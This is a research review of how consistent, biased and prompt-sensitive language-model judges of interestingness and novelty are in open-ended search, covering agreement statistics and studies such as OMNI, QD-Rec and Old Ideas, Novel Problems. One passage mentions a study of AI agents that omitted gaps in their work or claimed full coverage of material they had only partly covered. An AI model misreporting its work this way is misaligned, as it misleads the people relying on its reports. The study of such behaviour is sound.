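# How reliable are language models as judges of interestingness? Consistency, self-preference and prompt sensitivity

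## How open-ended search uses a model's judgment of interestingness

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods that keep producing new items without a fixed goal. These items may be practice tasks for a robot, computer programs, images, mathematical theorems or research ideas. Because there is no target to measure progress against, the search needs another way to decide which items to keep. Many recent systems ask a language model whether a new item is interesting, novel or better than what the system already has. A model in this role is called a judge, the item it rates is a candidate, and the store of accepted items is the archive.

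The search runs as a loop. In each round, called a generation, a program takes an item from the archive, makes a variation on it, and either keeps the variation in the archive or discards it, depending on the judge's verdict. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a simple version of this loop to generate short stories about a spy and a politician. Its archive is a grid, with one axis running from romance to horror and the other from happy to tragic endings. In each generation, the program picks an existing story at random and includes it in a prompt, and a language model writes a new story along similar lines. A second model places the new story on the grid and estimates its quality. The story enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the story already there. ShinkaEvolve runs a similar loop on computer programs.

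Everything the loop makes later descends from what it kept earlier. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, shows why that can be an advantage. Visitors bred images by choosing among random mutations of earlier ones, and one line of descent went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that evolution aimed directly at known Picbreeder images fails to reproduce them. A person who wanted a car would have discarded the frog. If a model acting as judge discards an image like the frog, the search also loses whatever would have descended from it, and nobody will notice the loss.

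### Why interestingness resists a formula

A formula that measures only novelty can't replace a model's judgment of interestingness, because television static shows a new picture at every instant and nobody wants to watch it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) therefore defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Novel means that, whatever the observer has learned so far, some later product will be harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnable means that a longer history of past products makes a given future product easier to predict. Static stops being novel in this sense once the observer has learned that it is uniform noise. A television that jumps between unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next one. In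 the paper, the observer's loss function, which is the rule for scoring prediction errors, determines which features of a product matter, so that decision falls to whoever chooses the observer.

Mathematics supplies clearer counterexamples, because researchers can compute the proposed formulas exactly. One popular formula divides the length of a proof by the length of the statement. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that this ratio can be high for a routine calculation that is quick to state and tedious to verify. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is famous but very short, which counts against it under this formula. Selecting for novelty would admit dull generalisations and exclude reformulations that add no new fact but shorten many proofs. Gangloff also tested the formulas on Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics whose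 contributors list the main results of each file. The proof-to-statement ratio ranked a listed main result above an unlisted theorem from the same subfield in 68.5% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A weighted combination of features reached 78.3%.

A search that optimises for any formula will also, given enough generations, find candidates that score well but lack the quality the formula was meant to capture (Goodhart's law). In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) to judge interestingness instead. They reasoned that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that writing has learned the notion without anyone having to define it.

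The main test of OMNI took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 tasks they counted as interesting, such as collecting wood, with 90 boring repeats ("collect 2 wood", "collect 3 wood") and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. A learning-progress rule, which favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, avoided the impossible tasks but still selected the repeats. OMNI added GPT-3 to this rule as a judge of interestingness. It marks the task the agent does best as interesting, prompts GPT-3 to identify which remaining tasks are boring by comparison, and repeats this until every task has a label. It then multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. Its agents learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks to a success rate of at least 20%, against 9 with learning progress alone and 3 with uniform random choice.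 They did about as well as agents guided by the researchers' own labels.

GPT-3's match with the oracle is thin evidence that the model shares a general human sense of the interesting. Its prompt contained three worked examples, each of which labeled numerical repeats of a task the agent had mastered "False". GPT-3 only had to extend that pattern, in a game where the researchers had decided in advance what was boring. The experiment is still good evidence that such verdicts can usefully steer a search. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to the model's judgments too, once someone trains a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting.

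### The forms of the question

Later systems put the question in different ways, and the form determines what a wrong answer can damage.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each candidate on its own. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* prompts the model for a "yes" or "no" on quality, then computes a continuous score from the log-probabilities of the two answers. This score determines which candidate keeps a grid cell.

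In pairwise judging, a model picks the better of two candidates. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, showed GPT-4 pairs of images from a simulated robot's desk and from a dungeon game, and asked which was more interesting, allowing "neither" as an answer. They then trained a separate network to give each image a reward consistent with those choices. An exploring agent seeks out this reward, along with situations it cannot yet predict. GPT-4 makes all its comparisons before that exploration begins. Random errors in single comparisons should partly cancel out when the network learns from many of them, but a consistent preference for the wrong sort of image would carry over into the reward.

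An admission check is a yes-or-no decision on whether to accept a candidate. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the successor to OMNI, has a language model compare each new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and discards the task before any agent trains on it if the model judges it uninteresting. Automated Capability Discovery, which generates tasks for testing models, also compares new tasks with similar existing ones.

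The judge can also pick from a list. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, in place of the human visitors. In each session the model starts from an archived image or a random population. It then sees 15 images at a time and picks one or more as parents for the next 15. After 20 rounds it publishes one image to the archive. Separate instances of the model rate archived images from 1 to 5. These ratings help decide which images appear in the sample of 100 from which later sessions start, so a low rating can keep an image out of the sample but never removes it from the archive.

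*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) combines several forms of judgment in a search for recommendations. Each recommendation consists of an item from a fixed pool, such as a company to acquire, and a written reason for choosing it. In each round, an algorithm selects an item, Claude Sonnet 5 writes the reason, and GPT-5.6 Terra judges the result. The judge comes from a different developer because models may favour text from their own family. It gives a score from 0 to 10, then checks whether the recommendation is novel compared with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. A novel recommendation enters the archive immediately. One that fails the check replaces its nearest neighbour only if it wins a blind comparison, in which the judge isn't told which of the two is new.

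Here the search uses the score to choose items for later rounds, not to decide admission, so an inflated score for one kind of company leads to more attempts at similar companies. A recommendation wrongly judged novel is admitted without any quality comparison.

### Consistency, bias and validity

People use "reliable" loosely for several properties of a judge that need different tests. A judge may give different answers when asked exactly the same question again. This variation is random error, and much of it comes from the sampling a language model uses to choose its words. A judge may also lean in a fixed direction, such as towards the longer candidate or the one shown first, which is bias. Asking fifty times and taking the majority removes most of the random error but none of the bias. A judge is valid if its verdicts track what people find interesting.

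OMNI reports a bias in GPT-3's judgments that repeating the queries would not have exposed. In another Crafter experiment, the researchers added synonyms of existing tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and GPT-3 labelled them boring. The agent, however, had no prior knowledge of language and had to learn each phrase as a separate task. Agents trained with GPT-3's labels learned 307 tasks in all, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 using the oracle's labels, although GPT-3's labels still helped on the interesting tasks. When Zhang and colleagues explained in the prompt that the agent knew no language, the labels changed and the total rose to 393. Most people would probably also call "gather wood" boring after "collect wood", but the original labels were wrong for training that agent. A test of validity therefore has to specify the purpose for which the labels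 should be correct.

OMNI stored GPT-3's answers and reused them whenever a prompt recurred, including in other runs. This can make the judge look more consistent than it is. Reusing an answer repeats any random error in it, so runs that draw on the same stored answers share some of the same random errors, and the variation between runs understates those errors.

Testing whether a judge's scores are valid requires a human standard independent of the judge. For children's books, one of its four test domains, QD-Rec uses a reader's own past ratings instead of the judge's scores. Gangloff took theorems that mathematicians had singled out and had a language model write dull variants of each, such as special cases and weaker versions. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% expected by chance. This success is modest,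 but the comparison is closely relevant to open-ended search because an admission check compares each candidate with its closest relatives.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a judge compares the same two candidates 50 times and picks A 43 times and B 7 times. Its flip rate, the share of trials that disagree with its majority verdict, is 7/50, or 14%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) writes this as one minus the share of the most common verdict. The flip rate cannot exceed 50% with two possible verdicts, or 67% if ties are allowed. Two new trials would disagree with each other more often than the flip rate, about 24% of the time in this example (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

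A flip rate measures random error alone only if the question stays identical. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that always favoured the first position would flip whenever the order changed, even with no random error.

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts on many candidates, whether from two judges or from two runs of one judge. It corrects the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, for the agreement that chance would produce, *p*ₑ:

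κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the verdicts in each set kept their proportions of "yes" and "no" but were assigned to the candidates at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Yagubyan compared the majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 29 pairs of answers, rated for general quality, not interestingness. The two judges agreed on 22 pairs (76%), and kappa was 0.51, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%.

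The correction matters most when a judge admits nearly everything. Take an invented case of 100 candidates and two runs of one judge, each of which admits 95:

| | Run 2 admits | Run 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 admits | 91 | 4 |
| Run 1 rejects | 4 | 1 |

Each run rejected five of the 100 candidates, but only one candidate was rejected by both. The runs therefore agree on 92 candidates, barely above the 90.5% expected by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), and kappa is only 0.16. If each run had admitted half the candidates, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. If a judge admits everything, its runs agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is also unstable when rejections are this rare. With two shared rejections instead of one, it would be 0.37. It is better to report the four counts as well: candidates admitted by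 both runs, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

The usual measure of reliability for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between candidates. If a judge scores three candidates twice, giving 4 and 4, 6 and 6, and 7 and 9, the estimated variance between candidates is 3.67 and the variance from disagreement between runs is 0.67, so the intraclass correlation is 3.67/4.33, or 0.85. If the scores are instead 6 and 6, 7 and 7, and 7 and 9, the judge disagrees with itself just as much, but the candidates are closer together and the correlation falls to 0.50. A judge can therefore have a high intraclass correlation on a mixed batch and a low one on the near-duplicates that a mature archive receives. These examples use ICC(2,1), which describes the reliability of a single score rather than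 an average, and which is lower when one run tends to score everything higher than another.

A flip rate measures how often a judge departs from its own majority verdict, not how often it is wrong. Yagubyan applies an average flip rate of 13.6% to a 100-question benchmark and describes the result as 13.6 "incorrect outcomes" per run. That would be the expected number of errors only if the majority were always right. Suppose that 43 of 50 trials label a candidate interesting and that people find it dull. The flip rate is 14%, the error rate is 86%, and a majority vote would raise the error rate to 100%. A judge that always picks the longer text never flips, but it is wrong whenever the shorter one is better. If two candidates are equally good, a judge can flip half the time without making a mistake.

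## Repeated trials: how often a judge changes its own verdict

Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6% comes from 29 pairs of answers to tasks in ten categories, including coding, mathematics, ethics and roleplay. GPT-4o wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4o-mini wrote the other. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and, in separate calls, scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

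| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate on one pair | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs that never flipped | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Reliability of a single score (intraclass correlation) | 0.58 | 0.77 |

On more than half the pairs, GPT-4o-mini departed from its usual verdict in at most 2 of 50 trials, and a minority of pairs produced most of the flips. On the least stable pair, a reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 22 of 50 trials, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. GPT-4o-mini flipped more often on coding comparisons (39% of the time, against 22% for GPT-4.1-mini), while GPT-4.1-mini flipped more often on reasoning comparisons (32%, against 11%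 for GPT-4o-mini). Each category held only two to four tasks, so these differences may be chance.

Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good but differed in style or approach, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The 13.6% flip rate therefore comes from a stress test of quality judgments. Verdicts should flip less often when a judge decides whether to admit an obvious repeat, such as "collect 3 wood" after "collect 2 wood". But a comparison between a new candidate and its nearest neighbour in a full archive could easily be as close as Yagubyan's pairs.

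In other repeat tests, the verdicts that change are also the close ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. When Jev graded a set of chemistry answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

A factual question can produce much steadier verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 examined 774 cases in which an AI agent had covered only part of its assigned material. It classified each agent as admitting the gap, omitting it or claiming full coverage. All eight repeats agreed in 91.1% of cases, and only 2.3% of individual verdicts differed from the majority. Most of the split cases were between omitting the gap and claiming full coverage. Opus 4.8 is also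 a much stronger model than Yagubyan's judges, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the question and how much to the judge.

### Temperature zero

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable option, so the same prompt should give the same verdict every time.

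GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on 7 of Yagubyan's 29 pairs at temperature zero, and on one of them it split evenly. Yagubyan attributes these flips to the servers that run the model, but the shuffled order of the answers could also have caused them. The temperature-zero test also used 10 trials per pair instead of 50, so it slightly underestimates the flip rate on close pairs.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, always showed the same answer first, so changes in order could not affect the verdicts. Four judges ran ten times each at temperature zero on three benchmarks. In one of these, Arena-Hard, the judge compares a model's answers to 500 user prompts with answers from an early GPT-4. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 5.2% of these comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates aren't directly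 comparable with Yagubyan's, which count departures from the majority verdict.

Ayyagari suspects that verdicts change because of rounding. Computers round the results of long sums, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Some of the calls may have returned stored answers, in which case the true rates of change are higher.

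Haiku is probably less consistent on close calls than its low figure suggests. In a pilot with 80 prompts, where both answers came from neighbouring Gemini models, two Haiku runs disagreed 2.9% of the time, about twenty times as often as in the main test. The verdict format also differed between the two tests, but the closer pairs are the more likely explanation.

These flips had little effect on the benchmark's overall results. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same models in the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, because each model's score averages hundreds of comparisons. In an open-ended loop, flips often don't average out this way, since a single verdict may decide whether a candidate enters the archive.

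### Choosing a winner and scoring separately

Yagubyan's judges often named a winner even when they gave the two answers nearly the same score. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across the 29 tasks, neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher than the other's. Yagubyan calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap and concludes that asking for a winner amplifies differences that don't exist.

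The data don't rule out real preferences on individual pairs. The significance test checked whether one model's answers scored higher across all the tasks together. A judge that clearly preferred GPT-4o on half the tasks and GPT-4o-mini on the other half would show no overall difference. The observed gaps are also larger than random error would produce. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so two averages of 50 scores with no real difference between them would typically be about 0.1 points apart. Both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room on the scale for a difference to show. A direct comparison may reveal small differences that separate scores miss.

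A pairwise verdict doesn't measure how much better the winner is. In QD-Rec, a recommendation that wins the blind comparison replaces its neighbour whether it is far better or almost equal. Replacing a recommendation with an equally good one doesn't lower quality, but it means that chance partly determines which recommendation later candidates descend from.

### Repeated judgments of surprise, novelty and interest

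Few repeat tests measure anything close to interestingness. In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) asked topologists and language models which of two formal proofs takes the less standard route to its result. GPT-5-mini changed its choice on 17 of 100 presentations between two runs with identical settings. The 100 presentations included 12 hand-picked pairs, each shown three times. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, each tested with two versions of the prompt, chose the same proof all three times for 9 to 11 of the 12 pairs.

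Three mathematicians were consistent on 9, 11 and 11 of these pairs, so the models were about as consistent as the experts. Somani had excluded a fourth mathematician, who was consistent on only 4 and spent about seven seconds on each pair, so the human figures come only from people who had passed a consistency check. The other 64 pairs were less clear-cut on the whole, but the mathematicians saw them only once, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their minds on those.

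In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) measured how consistently a judge scored the same passages for surprise. A language model first continued an opening sentence for 4,500 tokens (words or word fragments) with no further instructions. The judge then read short passages from the result, each with the 600 tokens before it. It scored each passage from 0 to 10 for surprise, coherence and connection, meaning whether the passage joined distant parts of the text in a way that made sense. The judge scored each passage five times, and Ono Filho used the median.

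Claude Opus 5 scored each of 89 passages five times, and its scores for the same passage typically had a spread of 0.71 points. Claude Sonnet 5's spread was only 0.27, but it gave almost every passage a zero for connection. Ono Filho points out that a judge that always gives zero is consistent even if it can't tell passages apart.

A stronger test arose by accident when two versions of the experiment produced identical text and the judge scored each copy independently. On 79 passages, the two median scores for surprise matched exactly in 91% of cases and differed by 0.09 points on average. For coherence, the medians matched in 71% of cases. So the median of five calls to a recent model can be a very repeatable measure of surprise, at least on a mixed set of passages.

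The remaining random error still matters near a cutoff. One passage scored 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next, so an admission check with a threshold of 5 would have accepted it the first time and rejected it the second. Ono Filho therefore reports continuous scores and avoids pass marks.

Ono Filho also had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, score 140 of the passages. Its median surprise scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Opus 5, where 1 means identical order, and 0.75 on a second sample of 160 passages. Kimi was noisier than Opus 5, with a typical spread of 2.0 to 2.6 points between its five scores, but it ranked the main experimental conditions in much the same order. The correlations are higher than they would be for more similar passages, because these ranged from endless repetition to lively prose. Since the two models come from different developers,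 their agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking reflects one model family's preferences, though both could make the same mistake.

In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) showed GPT-4o 1,000 photographs from Flickr and asked five times whether each was interesting. GPT-4o gave the same answer at least four times out of five for 93.9% of the images, and 95.3% of those answers were "yes". Llama 3.2 answered "yes" for nearly every image.

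That consistency is almost worthless as evidence of judgment. A program that ignored the images and said "yes" at random 95% of the time would give the same answer at least four times out of five for about 98% of them. People did no better with the question. When five people each saw an image, nearly all the images they agreed on were judged interesting. A loop that used this question as its admission check would admit almost everything.

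Asking GPT-4o to compare two images gave more useful answers. It picked the same image at least four times out of five in 95.5% of pairs, while random choice would do so in 37.5%. But when Abdullahu and Grabner swapped the order of the images, GPT-4o chose the second image in both orders for 36% of pairs.

### What repeated calls can gain

Averaging several scores of the same candidate reduces random error, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. Suppose each score is the judge's long-run average for that candidate plus a random error. Let *C* be the variance of those long-run averages across candidates and *E* the variance of the error. The reliability of a single score is then

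ρ = *C* / (*C* + *E*)

Averaging *K* independent scores leaves *C* as it was and divides *E* by *K*. The reliability of the average is therefore *C* / (*C* + *E*/*K*), which is the same as

ρ*ₖ* = *K*ρ / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

Averaging five scores raises GPT-4o-mini's reliability from 0.58 to about 0.87, since (5 × 0.58) / (1 + 4 × 0.58) = 2.90 / 3.32 ≈ 0.87. GPT-4.1-mini's reliability rises from 0.77 to 0.94. The table also includes a hypothetical case in which GPT-4o-mini's random error stays the same but the variance between candidates is a quarter as large.

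| Scores averaged | GPT-4o-mini (0.58) | GPT-4.1-mini (0.77) | GPT-4o-mini, similar candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The similar candidates need 20 scores to reach the reliability that five gave before. A search that sets its number of calls early, while its candidates still vary widely, may need several times as many once the archive has filled with near-duplicates.

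Published reliabilities differ for the same reason. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of metaphors for familiarity, imageability and comprehensibility correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 between two sessions. The same model reached 0.58 in Yagubyan's experiment. The two studies used different prompts and measures, but their material also differed, since metaphors vary widely in familiarity and nearly all of Yagubyan's answers were good. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, isolated the effect of the material in a simulation. A judge that marked 4.72% of checklist items wrongly had a reliability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu measured consistency across checklist items, not across runs, but both kinds of reliability fall when the answers are similar in quality.

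To apply the formula, researchers first need an estimate of reliability from their own material. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), for example, correlates the average of two model calls with the average of two others, then uses Spearman–Brown to estimate the reliability of an average of five. This method fails when the model gives every item the same rating, because there is no variation to correlate.

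Spearman–Brown applies to averaged scores. For yes-or-no verdicts and choices between two candidates, the usual method is a majority vote. Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, a majority of three matched about 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 was needed to reach 95%.

Eleven votes is more than the average flip rate of 13.6% would suggest. If every pair had that rate, the majority of three votes would match the judge's usual verdict 95% of the time. Most pairs hardly need a second vote, but a few need very many. On a pair with a flip rate of 40%, the majority of 11 votes goes against the judge's usual verdict about 25% of the time, and the majority of 51 votes does so about 7% of the time. For the 15 least stable pairs, Yagubyan found that 15 votes gave 90% agreement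 with the full set and that even 50 did not give 95%. It makes sense to ask a few times about every candidate and keep asking only where the answers split, though if they split almost evenly, the judge has no clear preference to find.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on several benchmarks. When judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, the best judge, Qwen3-32B, reached a Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects agreement for chance, as kappa does) of 0.79 across its own runs, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 0.33. When picking the better of two conversations, Qwen3's alpha fell to 0.56, and it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Taking a vote across repeated runs can make verdicts more accurate.

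Haldar and Hockenmaier then compared two ways of getting a single verdict on the summaries, a majority vote over the three runs and one run with random sampling turned off. The vote raised Llama's accuracy against human labels from 59.1% to 61.4% and Qwen3's from 79.4% to 80.6%. Turning sampling off lowered them to 58.4% and 79.2%. Those losses are too small to show that sampling itself helps, but removing the variation clearly didn't make the verdicts more accurate. The gain from voting won't always be large. When Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, cut the calls from three to one in judging single research ideas for novelty, accuracy changed by less than five points.

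### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Repeated calls bring a score closer to the judge's own long-run average, which may be wrong. If a judge overrates a candidate by *b* points on average, the expected squared error of the mean of *K* scores is

*b*² + *E*/*K*

If a judge overrates a candidate by one point on average, and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in Yagubyan's data, the typical error (the square root of the expression) is 1.17 points for one score and 1.04 for the average of five. More calls can't reduce it below 1. Averaging also gives a false sense of precision, because the averaged scores vary less but are still centered on the wrong value.

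Ono Filho's experiment contained a bias that repeated scoring could not reveal. In some versions, the program interrupted the writing every 150 or 300 tokens with a sentence that changed the subject, rotating through four such sentences. The model learned the rotation and began copying what it had written the last time each sentence appeared. When the original was more than 600 tokens back, it was outside the judge's input, and the judge tended to score the copy as surprising and well connected. Interrupting every 150 tokens appeared to raise the connection score by 2.37 points, but the gain was only 0.71 among passages without copying. The judge had scored every passage five times, but more calls would not have exposed the copying, because each would have received the same 600 tokens.

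Using several different judges can cancel some errors that repeated calls to one judge can't, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open models on pairs of answers with a known better one, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. For *n* judges with an average error correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

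*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which makes these ten judges worth about 3.5. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.206, or about 4.9. Training the same model again gives even less independence, since two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

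## Changing the prompt and the archive shown to the judge

Repeating a question shows how steady a judge's answer is, but rewording the question can change the verdict on the same candidate. In a search that compares candidates with earlier ones, changing which archived items appear in the prompt can also change the verdict. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, released in October 2026, Sternlicht and colleagues varied these choices one at a time and measured the effect on the verdicts.

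### Research ideas of known novelty

Testing how well a judge assesses novelty requires ideas whose novelty is already known. The ideas used here came from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its peer reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the reviews for passages that called a paper's contribution original or unoriginal, and labelled each one. A doctoral student labelled 50 of these passages without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed on 47.

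A paper counted as novel if the conference accepted it, its average rating was in the top tenth for its research area, and most of its reviewers praised its originality while none disputed it. A paper counted as unoriginal if the conference rejected it, its rating was in the bottom tenth, and most reviewers disputed its originality while none affirmed it. That left 154 novel papers and 145 unoriginal ones. The judges read only the abstracts, after Opus 4.6 had removed the experimental results.

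The two groups come from opposite ends of the ratings, so they should be easy to tell apart. This also means the novel papers were better in general, so a judge could do well by recognising good papers instead of new ideas.

A second set paired the same 154 novel abstracts with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave Sonnet the name of a research area and asked it for a novel idea in one pass, without access to the literature. They assumed that each generated idea was less novel than the human-written abstract it was paired with.

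The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their training data end before the conference's submission deadline, so none could have learned the reviewers' opinions. Requiring this cutoff excluded newer models, so the results are for judges weaker than the best models of late 2026.

In the reference set-up, the prompt tells the judge to act as a conference reviewer and defines novelty. It then gives three warnings, the first being that merely combining existing methods doesn't count as novel. The judge compares each pair six times, three times in each order. The idea it picks more often wins, and a three-three split is a tie. For single ideas, the verdict is the majority of three calls.

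The researchers then tested one change at a time. They removed the warnings from the prompt, either alone or with the definition, or replaced the whole prompt with one of three short questions. In other tests, they added abstracts of related papers, lowered the judge's reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering), rewrote each idea as a two-part plan with a purpose and a mechanism, or cut the number of calls by two-thirds.

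### Wording and repetition

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the pairs of one human and one generated idea. A tie counts as wrong.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set-up | 77.9 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 86.4 | 63.0 | 39.6 |
| Warnings removed | 68.2 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 80.5 | 48.1 | 18.2 |
| Warnings and definition removed | 79.9 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 82.5 | 57.1 | 23.4 |
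| "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | 93.5 | 81.8 | 79.2 | 100 | 92.2 | 60.4 |
| "Which is novel?" | 40.9 | 76.0 | 56.5 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 36.4 |
| "Which did reviewers judge more novel?" | 59.7 | 59.1 | 50.6 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 33.1 |
| Related abstracts added | 72.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 | 86.4 | 78.6 | 51.9 |
| Low reasoning effort | 74.7 | 76.0 | 59.1 | 85.1 | 68.8 | – |
| Ideas rewritten as plans | 79.9 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 79.9 | 58.4 | 27.9 |
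| Two calls instead of six | 74.0 | 68.8 | 57.8 | 83.8 | 54.5 | 29.9 |

GPT-5.4 was right on 93.5% of 154 pairs of ideas when it was told that conference reviewers had judged one idea in each pair novel and the other not, and was asked which was which. When the prompt left out the reviewers and simply asked which idea was novel, the model was right on 40.9% of the same pairs. Its verdict changed on 86 pairs (55.8%). Some of these changes were to or from a tie, but the two prompts produced only 19 ties between them, so GPT-5.4 switched from one idea to the other on at least 67 pairs.

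GPT-5.2 lost only 5.8 points from the same change, and Opus 4.5 lost 33.8. The order was different again on the human-only pairs, where Opus 4.6 lost about 21 points and GPT-5.4 only about 7. Anyone testing those two judges on human papers would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier one.

Cutting the calls per pair from six to two lowered the judges' accuracy by between 2.6 and 9.7 points, mostly because of ties. With one call in each order, a judge that picks the first idea both times chooses each idea once, which produces a tie. If a tie counts as half right, no judge lost more than 2.6 points. Extra calls also did little to reduce the effect of the wording. The gap between GPT-5.4's results on the two short questions was 59.1 points with two calls per pair and 52.6 with six. Someone with a fixed budget would learn more from trying a second prompt than from tripling the calls to the first.

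Removing the warnings lowered every judge's score on these pairs by 6 to 21 points, but made little difference for most judges on the human-only pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas more often consist of known methods strung together, which is what the main warning was about. That would matter in an open-ended loop, where all the candidates are generated and many combine earlier ones.

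### Whether the prompts ask the same question

The prompts aren't equivalent, and the researchers don't claim they are. "Which is novel?" implies that exactly one of the two ideas is novel. The version that mentions reviewers adds that somebody has checked. A judge that uses this extra information isn't making a mistake.

But the right answer is the same in every case. If only one of two ideas is novel, it is also the more novel of the two. Someone building a search to keep the more novel of two candidates might use any of these prompts and expect the same winners.

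A more serious worry is that mentioning reviewers helps the judge work out which abstract came from a real conference paper. The results fit this. On the human-only pairs, where both ideas came from real papers, the question about reviewers left every judge within 4 points of its reference score. On the mixed pairs, it raised the scores of all six judges, and Opus 4.6 got every pair right.

To remove stylistic clues, the researchers repeated the test with every idea rewritten as a plan. GPT-5.4 then scored 90.3% when the question mentioned reviewers and 22.1% when it didn't, a wider gap than before. A plan still shows how specific an idea is, which may give away its source. But that clue can't explain all the differences in score, because the third short question also mentions reviewers, and all six judges scored between 21 and 34 points lower when asked which idea reviewers had judged *more*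 novel than when asked which they had judged novel.

GPT-5.4's answers to "Which is novel?" also conflict with its verdicts on single ideas. Its published scores imply that it called none of the 154 generated ideas novel when it judged ideas one at a time with the reference prompt. It picked the generated idea 76 times when asked "Which is novel?" about pairs.

### The labels on generated ideas

All the accuracy figures for the mixed pairs depend on the assumption that the human idea is more novel. To check this, the researchers asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from. They chose 25 pairs because the assumption looked most doubtful there: all 21 that Opus 4.6 had failed to get right in the reference set-up, and 4 that it had got wrong when GPT-5.4 wrote the generated ideas. Opus 4.6 had got the other 5 right. The professor chose the human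 idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

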